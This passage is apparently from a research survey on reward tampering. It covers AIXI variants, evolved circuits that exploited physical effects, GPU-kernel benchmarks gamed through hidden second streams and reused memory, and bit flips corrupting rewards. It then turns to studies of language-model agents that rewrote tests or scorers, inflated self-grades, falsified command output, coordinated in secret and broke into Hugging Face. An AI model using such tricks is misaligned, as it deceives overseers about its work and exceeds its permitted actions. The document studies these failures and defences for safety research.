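Researchers had generally assumed that such an agent fails. Wyeth and Hutter prove one failure in a very simple environment, where the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same digit as its reward. For some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model gives to the correct rewards falls to zero, because the model keeps assigning some probability to wrong rewards. For example, if it gave the right reward only a 90% chance on 100 occasions, the probability of the whole record would be below one in 30,000. By contrast, the original AIXI's probability can't fall below the weight it initially gave the program that copies each action as the reward.

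In the proof, an adversary chooses a sequence of actions that no computer program could generate. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce such a sequence itself, so the theorem doesn't show that the agent would behave badly in practice.

Joint AIXI's model provably learns to predict any deterministic environment whose percepts continue forever, whatever actions the adversary chooses, if its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Rescaling is needed because some of the programs joint AIXI considers stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. For example, if it gives 0.5 to a reward of 1, 0.1 to a reward of 0 and the remaining 0.4 to no further output, rescaling raises the first probability to 0.5/0.6, or 83%. Whether the model also learns environments that involve chance is an open question.

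Reward is part of the percept here, so a program in the modelled world produces it. That program could describe a magic box, a camera and a card, although Wyeth and Hutter don't study tampering. The calculation of the best action remains outside the modelled world. Suppose the model becomes almost certain that a fault will make the robot wait at every step from now on. The planner still compares waiting with searching, so it works out what would follow from searching even though the model gives searching almost no probability.

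Joint AIXI is offered as a way to study failures, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also emphasizes. That paper adds a reason to doubt joint AIXI as a design. Joint AIXI's behaviour probably falls outside the class of processes its own programs can represent, so the agent may be unable to model itself correctly.

Wyeth and Hutter prefer *reflective AIXI*, an earlier design by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It adds an oracle that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. This lets the agent consider hypotheses about worlds that contain agents like itself, and the agent no longer has to treat its own actions as an adversary's. A computer can approximate one such oracle ever more closely, so a practical approximation of the agent may be possible. The full model still assumes unlimited computation,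 and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how the agent would treat improvements to its own program.

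## Rewards that depend on hardware: evolved circuits, timed GPU code and silent errors

An agent in REALab can corrupt its reward by pushing a block but not by warming a chip, because the simulation contains only the interactions its programmers wrote. Real hardware has many more interactions, and engineers have encountered them while evolving circuits, rewarding language models for fast code and training large networks.

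### A circuit that used more than its wiring

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an evolutionary algorithm that designed a circuit by testing each candidate on a real chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells. A computer writes bits into the chip's memory to set what each cell does and which neighbouring cells it takes input from. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid, which takes 1,800 bits to configure.

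The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 for the other. It had no clock for timing the tones. Many people thought the task impossible because a signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, while the tones' periods are some hundred thousand times longer.

The algorithm started from 50 random bit strings. It loaded each one onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and measured the average output voltage during each burst. The score was the difference between the two tones' averages. The best string went into the next generation unchanged, and the others came from recombining and mutating high-ranking strings. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

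Thompson had to correct the score before this worked. The instrument that averaged the voltage read about 0.7% higher for one tone than for the other, even when the circuit just connected its input to its output. With the uncorrected score, evolution got stuck on these useless circuits. He rescaled the readings so that a plain connection scored zero.

To find out how the finished circuit worked, Thompson held cells at constant values and checked whether its behaviour changed. Only 32 cells mattered. Several of those had no connected path to the output. One sent its result to no other cell, yet holding it constant severely degraded the circuit. He suggests that such cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

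The circuit also depended on temperature and on its position on the chip. It worked across the 10-degree range of temperatures the chip had experienced during evolution, but its output began to flicker when Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. Moving the best circuit to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%, although a hundred more generations restored perfect performance.

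Nothing went wrong with the reward here, since the circuit did what Thompson wanted. But the logic diagram, the abstract description of the chip, leaves out the effects the circuit relied on. A causal influence diagram drawn from it would have no arrow from the disconnected cell to the output. The algorithm still found a way to use that cell's influence, because it only had to change bits and keep whatever scored well.

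### An oscillator that was a radio

In another experiment, the same kind of search found a way to score well without doing the task. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio* (2002), describe Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady alternating signal, from ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. The target was 25 kHz. In simplified notation, a circuit with output amplitude $a$ and average frequency $f$ scored

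$$a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\big(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\big)$$

Here $k$ is a scaling constant, and $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings taken over 2 milliseconds. The formula rewards a strong, steady signal near the target, but it doesn't require the circuit to generate that signal.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well but gave only a weak output with a rapidly fluctuating frequency. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and those signals happened to be stable enough over 2 milliseconds to score well. The circuits used the board's printed tracks, connected to an open switch, as an aerial.

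Layzell had foreseen a similar problem with the 50 Hz hum of the British mains, though not with the computers. Below 60 Hz the formula gave credit only for amplitude, so that the hum wouldn't count as oscillation. He had included the amplitude term deliberately, because transistors almost never oscillate by chance and without it there would have been almost nothing to reward at the start.

Other circuits stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope measuring them, and some when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Layzell simulated an oscillator that had worked in hardware, including all the stray capacitance he expected in the physical circuit, but the simulation did not oscillate.

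Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation can't reproduce this kind of discovery, because the experimenter has to specify in advance how the environment can affect a sensor. Two kinds of agent in the tampering proofs differ in the same way. A planner that searches inside a written model can exploit only what the model contains, while a search that tries candidates on the physical machine can exploit anything that changes the measured score, including effects the designer may not know about.

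### Running time and clock readings

Evolved circuits are a specialized field, but the same difficulty arises when a language model earns reward for writing fast programs. Most such work concerns graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of calculations at once. A program that runs on a GPU is called a kernel, and CUDA is Nvidia's system for writing kernels. A widely used benchmark, KernelBench, sets 250 tasks, each with a reference program. A candidate has to return the same outputs, and its reward is

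$$r = \frac{t_{\text{reference}}}{t_{\text{candidate}}}$$

In theory, running time is a function of the program, its input and the machine, and it includes everything up to the end of the last operation. A benchmark can't compute that function, so it reads a clock twice and subtracts, which is valid only if all the work happened between the two readings.

This is a fair assumption for a processor that does one thing at a time. With a GPU, the main processor places jobs in a queue, called a stream, and carries on without waiting for them. The GPU can work through several streams at once. KernelBench placed one marker in the main stream before the candidate's jobs and another after them, and the GPU recorded when it reached each marker.

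Suppose the reference and a candidate both take 10 milliseconds, but the candidate puts its work in a second stream. The main stream then has almost nothing between its markers, so the GPU reaches the second marker after, say, 0.1 milliseconds. The clock is accurate and the division is correct, but the measured interval leaves out the candidate's work, so the reward is 10/0.1 = 100 although the true speedup is 1. The answer also passes, because the benchmark waits for the whole GPU to finish before checking it.

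Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, found that their model had learned to do this. In their first implementation, 82 of 250 generated programs (32.8%) exploited the second stream, producing a false 18-fold overall speedup. They fixed the timer by making the main stream wait for all the others before the second marker. CUDA-L1 now reports a mean speedup of 3.12 times and a median of 1.42.

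The model found other errors in the measurement. Some programs returned an object that held the inputs and calculated the answer only when the correctness check accessed it, after the clock had stopped. GitHub users discovered this error. Other programs reduced the size of the problem, or stored an answer and returned it whenever a later input had the same memory address.

Li and colleagues control carefully for random variation in the timings. During training, each candidate runs repeatedly for 30 minutes on a GPU reserved for it, in random order with the reference. The reward is the median of seven averages. If a speedup exceeds 3, or twice the previous best, a second GPU of the same type has to reproduce it to within 10%. These precautions reduce the effect of noise, but they don't catch a program that hides its work in a second stream, because it does so on every run and every GPU. Without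 the repaired timer, the measurements would be consistent but would leave out the hidden work.

A commenter on the Hugging Face page for *CUDA-L1* reported that outside testers had found timings without proper synchronization, memory caches that weren't cleared between runs, and reference programs that were too slow for a fair comparison. The last problem is in the tasks themselves. For example, one KernelBench task multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, by another matrix. The reference program multiplies all the zeros, while CUDA-L1 skips them and runs 64 times faster. This task alone adds about 0.25 to the mean speedup of 3.12. The speedup is real, but it's debatable whether it deserves that much credit.

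### Re-measuring reported speedups

In February 2025, Sakana AI, which also wrote up the Darwin Gödel Machine, announced that its AI CUDA Engineer had achieved speedups of 10 to 100 times by combining language models with evolutionary search. Outside analysts couldn't reproduce them. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company admitted that the system had sometimes bypassed the correctness check by exploiting how the evaluation program handled memory.

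Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark, describes how reused memory can defeat such a check. The kernel does nothing, and the checker reads its "output" from memory where the reference program has just left the right answer.

When *EvoEngineer* (2025) tested the kernels Sakana AI had released, the speedup fell from 1.13 to 0.82, so they ran slower than the reference. The number of successful tasks fell from 63 to 22. The comparison is rough because the original figures came from unpublished scripts. A replication with the exploit removed reached a median speedup of 1.10, so the method did produce faster code, though the gains were far smaller.

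In a comparison in *KernelFoundry* (2026), the speedup of one of Sakana AI's convolution kernels fell from 1.88 to 1.21 when re-measured, while another's rose from 1.24 to 1.53. Differences in hardware and test conditions may explain part of these changes, which makes it hard to treat a speedup as a property of the program alone.

Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined 200 KernelBench tasks in their revised report, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, and classed nearly 90 as compromised. Without those tasks, their own system's average speedup dropped from 3.13 to 1.49. In one compromised task, the last main step is a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into fractions that add up to 1. The list has only one entry, so the result is always 1, whatever the earlier steps produce. A kernel that hard-coded that constant ran over 120 times faster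 than the reference. This is reward gaming, because the clock and the checker both worked and the task was badly designed.

The Stanford lab made many tasks larger because some finished in microseconds, when starting a kernel can take up most of the total time. Suppose starting takes 0.01 milliseconds and the calculation takes 0.003. Halving the calculation time cuts the total from 0.013 to 0.0115 milliseconds, an apparent speedup of only 1.13 times. If the calculation takes 7 milliseconds, halving it gives an apparent speedup of almost exactly 2 times.

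The lab also recommends comparing each result with what the hardware can physically do. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and an Nvidia H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion per second in the number format used. No honest program can finish in less than

$$\frac{137 \times 10^{9}}{990 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.138 \text{ milliseconds}$$

This check is useful because it doesn't rely on the benchmark's clock. But it catches only impossible times, so a program that takes 2 milliseconds but appears to take 0.5 milliseconds would pass. The lab reports that new exploits keep appearing after it patches the old ones, and it advises people to inspect high-scoring code themselves.

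### Hardware that returns wrong answers

The GPUs in these timing cases did their calculations correctly. In *silent data corruption*, a processor or memory chip produces a wrong result and gives no sign of it. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) attributes most cases in large training runs to hidden defects that cause errors only under certain conditions or after prolonged stress on the hardware. It ran the same training on healthy machines and on machines that a company's monitoring had flagged as faulty. The software made every calculation repeatable, so differences in the results could reveal the faulty hardware.

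*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) reports that a silent error can behave like harmless noise, cause a brief spike in the training loss, or permanently change a model's parameters. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that when an error occurs while the model computes its predictions, the effect depends mainly on the error's location. Errors in one part of the attention mechanism, which determines how strongly each word draws on others, caused lasting deviations. When an error occurs while the model computes its updates, the danger depends mainly on the numbers' exponents.

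These studies cover ordinary training on text, without a reward. In reinforcement learning the reward is one more number on the same hardware, and its exponent matters in the same way. Computers commonly store such a number in 32 bits: one for the sign $s$, eight for the exponent $e$ and 23 for the fraction $m$. The value is normally

$$(-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-127} \times (1+m)$$

The following table shows what happens to four possible speedup rewards when one exponent bit flips.

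| Correct reward | Highest exponent bit flipped | Lowest exponent bit flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1.7 \times 10^{38}$ | 1 |
| 1 | Infinity | 0.5 |
| 1.42 | Not a number | 0.71 |
| 3.12 | Practically 0 | 6.24 |

A reward of 0.5, for a program that runs at half the reference speed, has $e = 126$, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the first bit gives 11111110, which is 254, and the reward becomes $2^{127}$. "Not a number" is a code for an undefined result, and it spreads to any calculation that uses it. An engineer would soon notice a reward of "not a number" or infinity. The error in the last column is harder to notice, because a speedup of 6.24 is believable.

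The effect of the enormous reward depends on the next step in the program. CUDA-L1 compares the rewards in a group of programs by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In a group of eight where one reward is $1.7 \times 10^{38}$ and the others are near 1, the slow program scores $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$ and each of the others scores about −0.38, however good they are. CUDA-L1's limit of 1.5 on these scores would reduce the damage, but training would still reinforce the slowest program most. If the standard deviation is calculated in 32-bit arithmetic, the squares overflow to infinity and every program scores 0, so the model learns nothing from the group.

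Activity in nearby cells can also flip a bit in memory, an effect researchers call a disturbance error. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated such flips on an Nvidia A6000, a common workstation GPU also available in the cloud. According to *GPUThor* (2026), the flips made a machine-learning model less accurate, and later work used them to gain control of a whole system. *GPUThor* produced up to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier GPU studies. The highest figure it cites for ordinary computer memory is 550,000 flips per gigabyte, or roughly one bit in 15,000.

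Disturbance errors are a problem for any design that relies on write permissions. Permissions control which instructions may write to a memory location, but a disturbance error changes the location's contents without any instruction writing to it. One restatement of the Gödel machine describes the utility function as "read-only data", but the function would still be exposed to these errors if it were stored in vulnerable memory.

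### Accidental, selected and sought faults

A worn-out chip and a deliberate attack can produce the same wrong reward, but it still matters which one occurred because different remedies work for each.

An *accidental* fault happens for reasons unrelated to the reward it produces. A fault is *selected* if certain behaviour reliably causes it and a search or training process keeps that behaviour for its higher score. The evolved radio is a clear example, since a string of configuration bits can't intend anything. An agent *seeks* a fault if it predicts that the fault would serve its objective and acts to bring it about, as people did in the memory-disturbance experiments.

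Repeating a measurement distinguishes accidental faults from selected ones, just as recalculating a plan's value would catch a random error but not the memory tile. If a random glitch inflates one score in a thousand and the experimenter remeasures ten programs with inflated scores, the chance that any of them gets a second glitch is about 1%, whereas a program whose own code causes the inflation will get an inflated score every time.

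It is harder to tell whether a model looked for a fault or training selected for programs that happened to exploit it. The CUDA-L1 model saw earlier programs with their speedups and had to analyze why some were faster before writing a new one. It may have worked out that the timer does not measure work on a second stream, or only noticed that programs with a second stream scored well. Training may also have strengthened the habit without the model doing either. The 32.8% share of programs affected is compatible with all three explanations.

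Training can also select for behavior that triggers an accidental hardware fault. Suppose a defective GPU returns rewards that are too high, but only after a particular sequence of operations. Candidates first run that sequence by chance, and training then makes it more common because the candidates that use it score higher. This could happen with defects that appear only under certain conditions, like those in the study of faulty training machines.

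The proofs about motive concern faults that an agent tries to cause. Current-reward-function optimization can remove an agent's reason to cause a bit flip, but a flip that happens anyway can still make its planner choose the wrong plan. Decoupled approval also covers some faults that arise through selection, depending on whether they change all scores equally.

### What the defences catch

*Error-correcting memory* stores a few extra bits with each block of data, calculated from its contents. A common version can repair one flipped bit per block and detect two. This works very well when flips are rare and independent, because three in the same block are then extremely unlikely, but disturbance errors can be correlated. Nvidia recommends error correction as the main defence against them on GPUs, but *GPUThor* demonstrates attacks that succeed despite it and calls it an insecure mitigation.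 The extra bits also protect only what the processor wrote, so if a faulty processor calculates a reward of 6.24 instead of 3.12, the memory will preserve 6.24.

Repeating the calculation can catch that error if the fault is intermittent. Altenbernd and Wiesner look for suspicious updates and recompute the latest training step when they find one. This effectively limited the damage in models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters, but it depends on the error looking suspicious. Xia and colleagues always recompute the most vulnerable part of the attention mechanism, monitor other signals and rescale the updates. This kept training close to a fault-free run in two small models and added between 1.65% and 6.76% to the running time. On a 30-day run, that would be about half a day to two days, much less than doing everything twice would add. But a permanently defective circuit can return the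 same wrong answer every time.

A separate machine is less likely to have the same defect. But the comparison only works if both machines calculate in exactly the same order, because computers round after each step. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, starting from 100,000,000, adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. If two working machines can disagree like this, the designer has to allow small differences, so small errors go undetected. CUDA-L1's check on a second GPU allows differences of up to 10%.

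Identical machines can also share a weakness. Thompson proposed testing each evolved circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit couldn't score well by relying on one chip's peculiarities. If the test boards had been in different rooms, this might have exposed some of the oscillators that depended on a particular laboratory. It would not have caught the programs that used a second stream, because the mistake was in the timing code, which every GPU would have run.

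## Language-model agents that altered or inflated their own scores

The programs that CUDA-L1 generated exploited a flaw in the timer without changing the timing code. A language-model agent, which reads files and runs commands, may also be able to rewrite the code that scores it.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained a model on a sequence of tasks where it could earn reward improperly. The early tasks rewarded it for agreeing with users' political views, and later ones let it alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The researchers then gave it a new task in which it could edit a file containing a mock version of its own reward code. It edited the file in well under 1% of trials, and in some of those it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. The model had never earned reward for editing such a file, so habits from the milder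 tasks had apparently carried over.

### Cheating for a score that changes nothing

A year later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, found commercial models interfering with scoring code in its ordinary tests. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) focuses on OpenAI's o3. When asked for a fast GPU program, o3 returned the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated and disabled part of the timing. In other runs, it changed the equality test so that every answer counted as right, or replaced the evaluator with one that always gave a perfect score.

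An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it cheated in every run. The model could read the whole scoring function in RE-Bench, and METR suspects that this gave it the idea of cheating and made the function easier to bypass. But the model may have cheated more on RE-Bench simply because the tasks were harder.

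Ignorance of what people wanted doesn't explain most of this. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. Telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect. It still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt described the task as helping scientists with real-world research, though METR concedes that the model could probably detect that the story was contrived.

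The counts are probably too low. METR compared two ways of finding cheating in runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Inspecting unusually high scores turned up three cases, and asking another model to review the runs turned up four. Two cases were found by both methods, so METR found five in total. If the methods miss cases independently, the standard estimate for overlapping counts is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6 cases, but this is only a rough guess because the numbers are so small.

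Others have seen similar behaviour. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* compared five models in four scenarios and found that o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) mentions many cases of cheating by GPT-5, a later OpenAI model.

METR's scores don't feed back into the models' training, so an altered score can't reinforce the behaviour that produced it. METR treats the cheating as evidence about earlier training, in which similar tricks presumably earned reward.

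### When training rewards the tampering

When an agent alters its score during training, the altered score becomes its reward and makes it more likely to alter the score again. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studied a deliberately simple case in which a model learning to write code could also edit the function that tested it. The model learned to replace the tests with statements that always passed. The paper does not present this setup as typical, and it notes that denying the model permission to edit the tests would usually be simpler than changing the model.

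*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, Anthropic, November 2025) examined whether learning to cheat has wider effects. The researchers told models about possible cheats through prompts or specially written documents, then trained them on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training program. Once the models had learned to use the cheats, they also misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work, cooperating with malicious people, or pretending to accept their training. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour *emergent misalignment*.

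Anthropic's models and training tasks are private, so Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open ones in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used programming problems whose scoring had three known flaws. For some models, the prompt included a description of the flaws and a request not to exploit them. Others had been trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the flaws, such as invented news articles and blog posts.

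With the prompt, all four models learned to cheat under most settings. With the documents alone, both Olmo models learned to cheat but neither GPT-OSS model did. Misbehaviour beyond cheating was uneven. In the documents-only runs where models learned to cheat, the average rate across the misalignment tests ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Much of that came from one test of whether a model would frame a colleague, which the worst model did 65% of the time.

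The documents also raised the average misalignment rate of two models before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen this in their own models. Some of the open models' misbehaviour may therefore come from training on documents about cheating rather than from being rewarded for it.

Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, left out the documents and gave no hints. They trained two open models, GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, on many coding tasks that allowed different ways of cheating, and both models learned to cheat. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before it overwrote the tests or copied the expected answers. In one environment with many tests it couldn't overwrite, GPT-OSS replaced the program that ran its commands with a dummy that always reported success.

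The trained models scored about zero on the six misalignment tests from Anthropic's study, except on one that Kimi had sometimes failed before training too. In a maze task, they could have found the file containing the reward function and exploited it, but they seldom looked. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks, with only a slight preference for using them, rather than a general drive for reward. This conclusion is closer to Turner's account of trained policies than to Cohen's, although the training may have been too short or too narrow to produce such a drive.

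A model can also become less honest in a narrower way. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tracked a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family as it learned to cheat on software tests. The model became more deceptive about tools over training, while a comparison model became less so.

The studies disagree about how far the damage spreads, but they agree that ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens tampering once a model has found it. METR warns that punishing the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat where the monitor won't detect it, as the REALab agent did when it learned to move the blocks a little at a time. METR suggests repairing the scoring function whenever the monitor finds a new exploit.

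### A model that marks its own work

If the designer lets a model write its own score, the model can inflate it without access to any files. Africa and Ting (2026) studied this arrangement in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* It is relevant because developers increasingly use models' judgments of their own answers in training.

They begin with a formal condition. The observed reward $\tilde R(o)$ depends only on the agent's observation $o$, while the intended reward $R^*(s)$ depends on the true state of the world. An action is *task-focused* if it affects the observation only by changing the world:

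$$O(o \mid s', a) = O(o \mid s')$$

Here $O$ is the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Africa and Ting assume that some other action, $a_w$, is available in every state and always brings an expected observed reward of 1, and that no task-focused action can bring more than $r_{\text{task}}$, which is below 1. They then prove that, for every task-focused action $a$,

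$$Q^*(s, a_w) - Q^*(s, a) \ge 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0$$

where $Q^*$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes the action and behaves optimally afterwards. The proof is short. Manipulating the score forever earns $1/(1-\gamma)$, the most that anything can earn. A task-focused action earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ now and $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ later. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9 and an $r_{\text{task}}$ of 0.2, manipulation is worth 10 and a task-focused first step at most 9.2.

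The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, since an action that guarantees the maximum reward forever beats any action that doesn't. The assumptions don't cover manipulation that sometimes fails or that somebody can later prevent. Manipulation also has no strict advantage if honest work can earn a perfect score.

In the experiment, a model wrote an answer and then a grade $g$ between 0 and 1. Africa and Ting compared three conditions:

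| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | What determines the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external measure of the answer's quality |
| Honest | Yes | The same external measure |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so they differed only in whether the grade controlled the reward. The models were Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, both small by current standards. They classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarized news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

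The effect was largest for summaries. In the Selfgrade condition, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95, while the measured quality of its summaries was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control condition. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average quality. For summaries, it reached about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition. For film reviews, it was about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition. In the Honest condition, grade inflation was close to zero or negative for film reviews and arithmetic.

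Control of the reward therefore accounts for about 0.37 of the inflation on summaries, but higher grades may explain only part of that. If the quality of the summaries in the Honest condition was about 0.20, as in the Control condition, the average grade rose from about 0.75 in the Honest condition to about 0.97 in the Selfgrade condition. In that case, higher grades account for about 0.22 of the 0.37, and worse summaries account for the other 0.15. The inflation of 0.55 in the Honest condition is also hard to interpret as overconfidence, because the quality measure, ROUGE, compares the words in a summary with those in a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can get a low score.

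Inflating grades didn't always mean giving up on the task. Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right in the Selfgrade condition.

The algebra behind decoupled approval helps explain the Honest condition. Once the model has written its answer, the external reward is the same whatever grade it gives, so the average direct effect of the reward on the grade is zero, just as a bonus that is equal for every query drops out of the expected update. Training on the answers can still shift the grades indirectly, because the same network produces both. But the reward does not favor accurate grades, so training does not directly correct a model that starts out overconfident.

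Africa and Ting call the Honest condition decoupled, meaning that the grade has no effect on the reward. Uesato and colleagues use the word for feedback about an action sampled separately from the one the agent takes, and none of the three conditions uses such feedback. Current-reward-function optimization wouldn't prevent the inflation, because the Selfgrade reward function returns the number the model writes. A planner that scored its options with this function would give itself a 1 without altering anything.

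Africa and Ting caution that removing the grade from the reward may not be enough for more capable models, which might inflate their grades to influence whether people deploy them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark for computer hacking. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a *flag*, a secret text that proves it got in. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into this way, which left many agents with tasks they could not complete.

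Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did next. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

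*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents worked out within four hours how ExploitGym generates its flags, which let them produce the right flag for any task. Submitting those flags would have earned them full marks, because OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check the record of each run and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. Their mistake was reasonable, since the benchmark's published scoring code does penalize agents for this, as one reader pointed out on the investigation's LessWrong page.

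The agents therefore spent days trying to defeat a check that OpenAI wasn't running. They built easier versions of the programs they were supposed to attack and set up devices to send back information about the scorer after an agent had submitted its work. They also learned to falsify the output of commands in their own records. METR found falsified output in about 7% of the records, though only in small and obvious tests. By July 13, the end of the period investigated, the agents had found no general way to fool the scorer.

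The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of this effort. Some agents were looking there for records of other ExploitGym runs that could show how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part. METR judged that they were mainly trying to understand the scorer, not to steal answers, and Greenblatt reports that this was the most common reason the agents gave in their reasoning.

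Much of this resembles Cohen's argument that a capable agent will use resources to find out where its reward comes from. But some agents deliberately ruined their own runs to get information for the others, which an agent concerned only with its own score would have no reason to do. The evidence is ambiguous because the agents that recruited these volunteers often chose ones with little budget left. One recruiter assured a volunteer that the volunteer had no score to lose, since it had already seen its flag and expected to fail.

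The incident also shows that an agent may act on a false belief about its reward process. A current-reward-function optimizer can evaluate its reward function directly, but these agents had to guess how the scorer worked. Their wrong guess led them to do far more damage than the real scorer gave them reason to.

The records were too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyze them. They found that it often adopted the agents' point of view. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and how the behaviour arose in training was outside the investigation's scope. One reader on LessWrong argued that OpenAI had too much editorial control for the report to count as independent, and another complained that the team was too small and its scope too narrow.

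Some benchmarks now include defences against such tampering. *sudo L7* (2026), a test of coding agents, takes each grade directly from the grading program rather than from a file the agent could edit. It also checks that the grading program matches the official release, stops any processes the agent has left running, and records possible signs of tampering, such as a reward file that exists before grading begins. These measures make tampering more difficult and easier to detect, but they depend on the agent being unable to interfere with the checking programs.

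### How these systems were trained

Whether any of these cases counts against the tampering proofs depends on how the models were trained and whether an altered score could affect them.

| Case | Could training reinforce the altered score? | What is known about the training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 in METR's tests | No, these were evaluations | Reinforcement learning, details private |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Yes | Reinforcement learning on Anthropic's coding tasks |
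| Golechha and colleagues | Yes | DAPO, mainly rewarding programs that pass tests |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Yes | Reinforcement learning on coding tasks |
| Africa and Ting, Selfgrade condition | Yes | REINFORCE, rewarding the model's own grade |
| Agents in the July incident | Not shown, these were evaluations | OpenAI withheld some details of the main model's training |

REINFORCE and DAPO both adjust a policy to make highly rewarded outputs more common. Neither involves current-reward-function optimization or decoupled approval, and nothing published about the other systems suggests that they used such methods. These cases therefore neither contradict nor support the proofs about those designs. They do count against the assumption in a plain MDP that a capable agent can't reach its scoring machinery.

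Decoupled approval would be difficult to apply to coding tasks. Suppose a model writes two programs independently, runs one, and learns only from the test results of the other, the queried program. If the program it runs replaces the scorer with a dummy that always reports success, every queried program gets the same score. As in the earlier example of a register that returns a constant, this reduces the advantage of honest programs but doesn't reverse it. However, a test suite, unlike a supervisor judging a proposed action, has to run the program it scores, so the queried program could tamper with its own result. This is the self-aggrandizing case that the theorem excludes. The designer could run each queried program in a sealed copy of the computer, but this would work only if the program couldn't break the seal.
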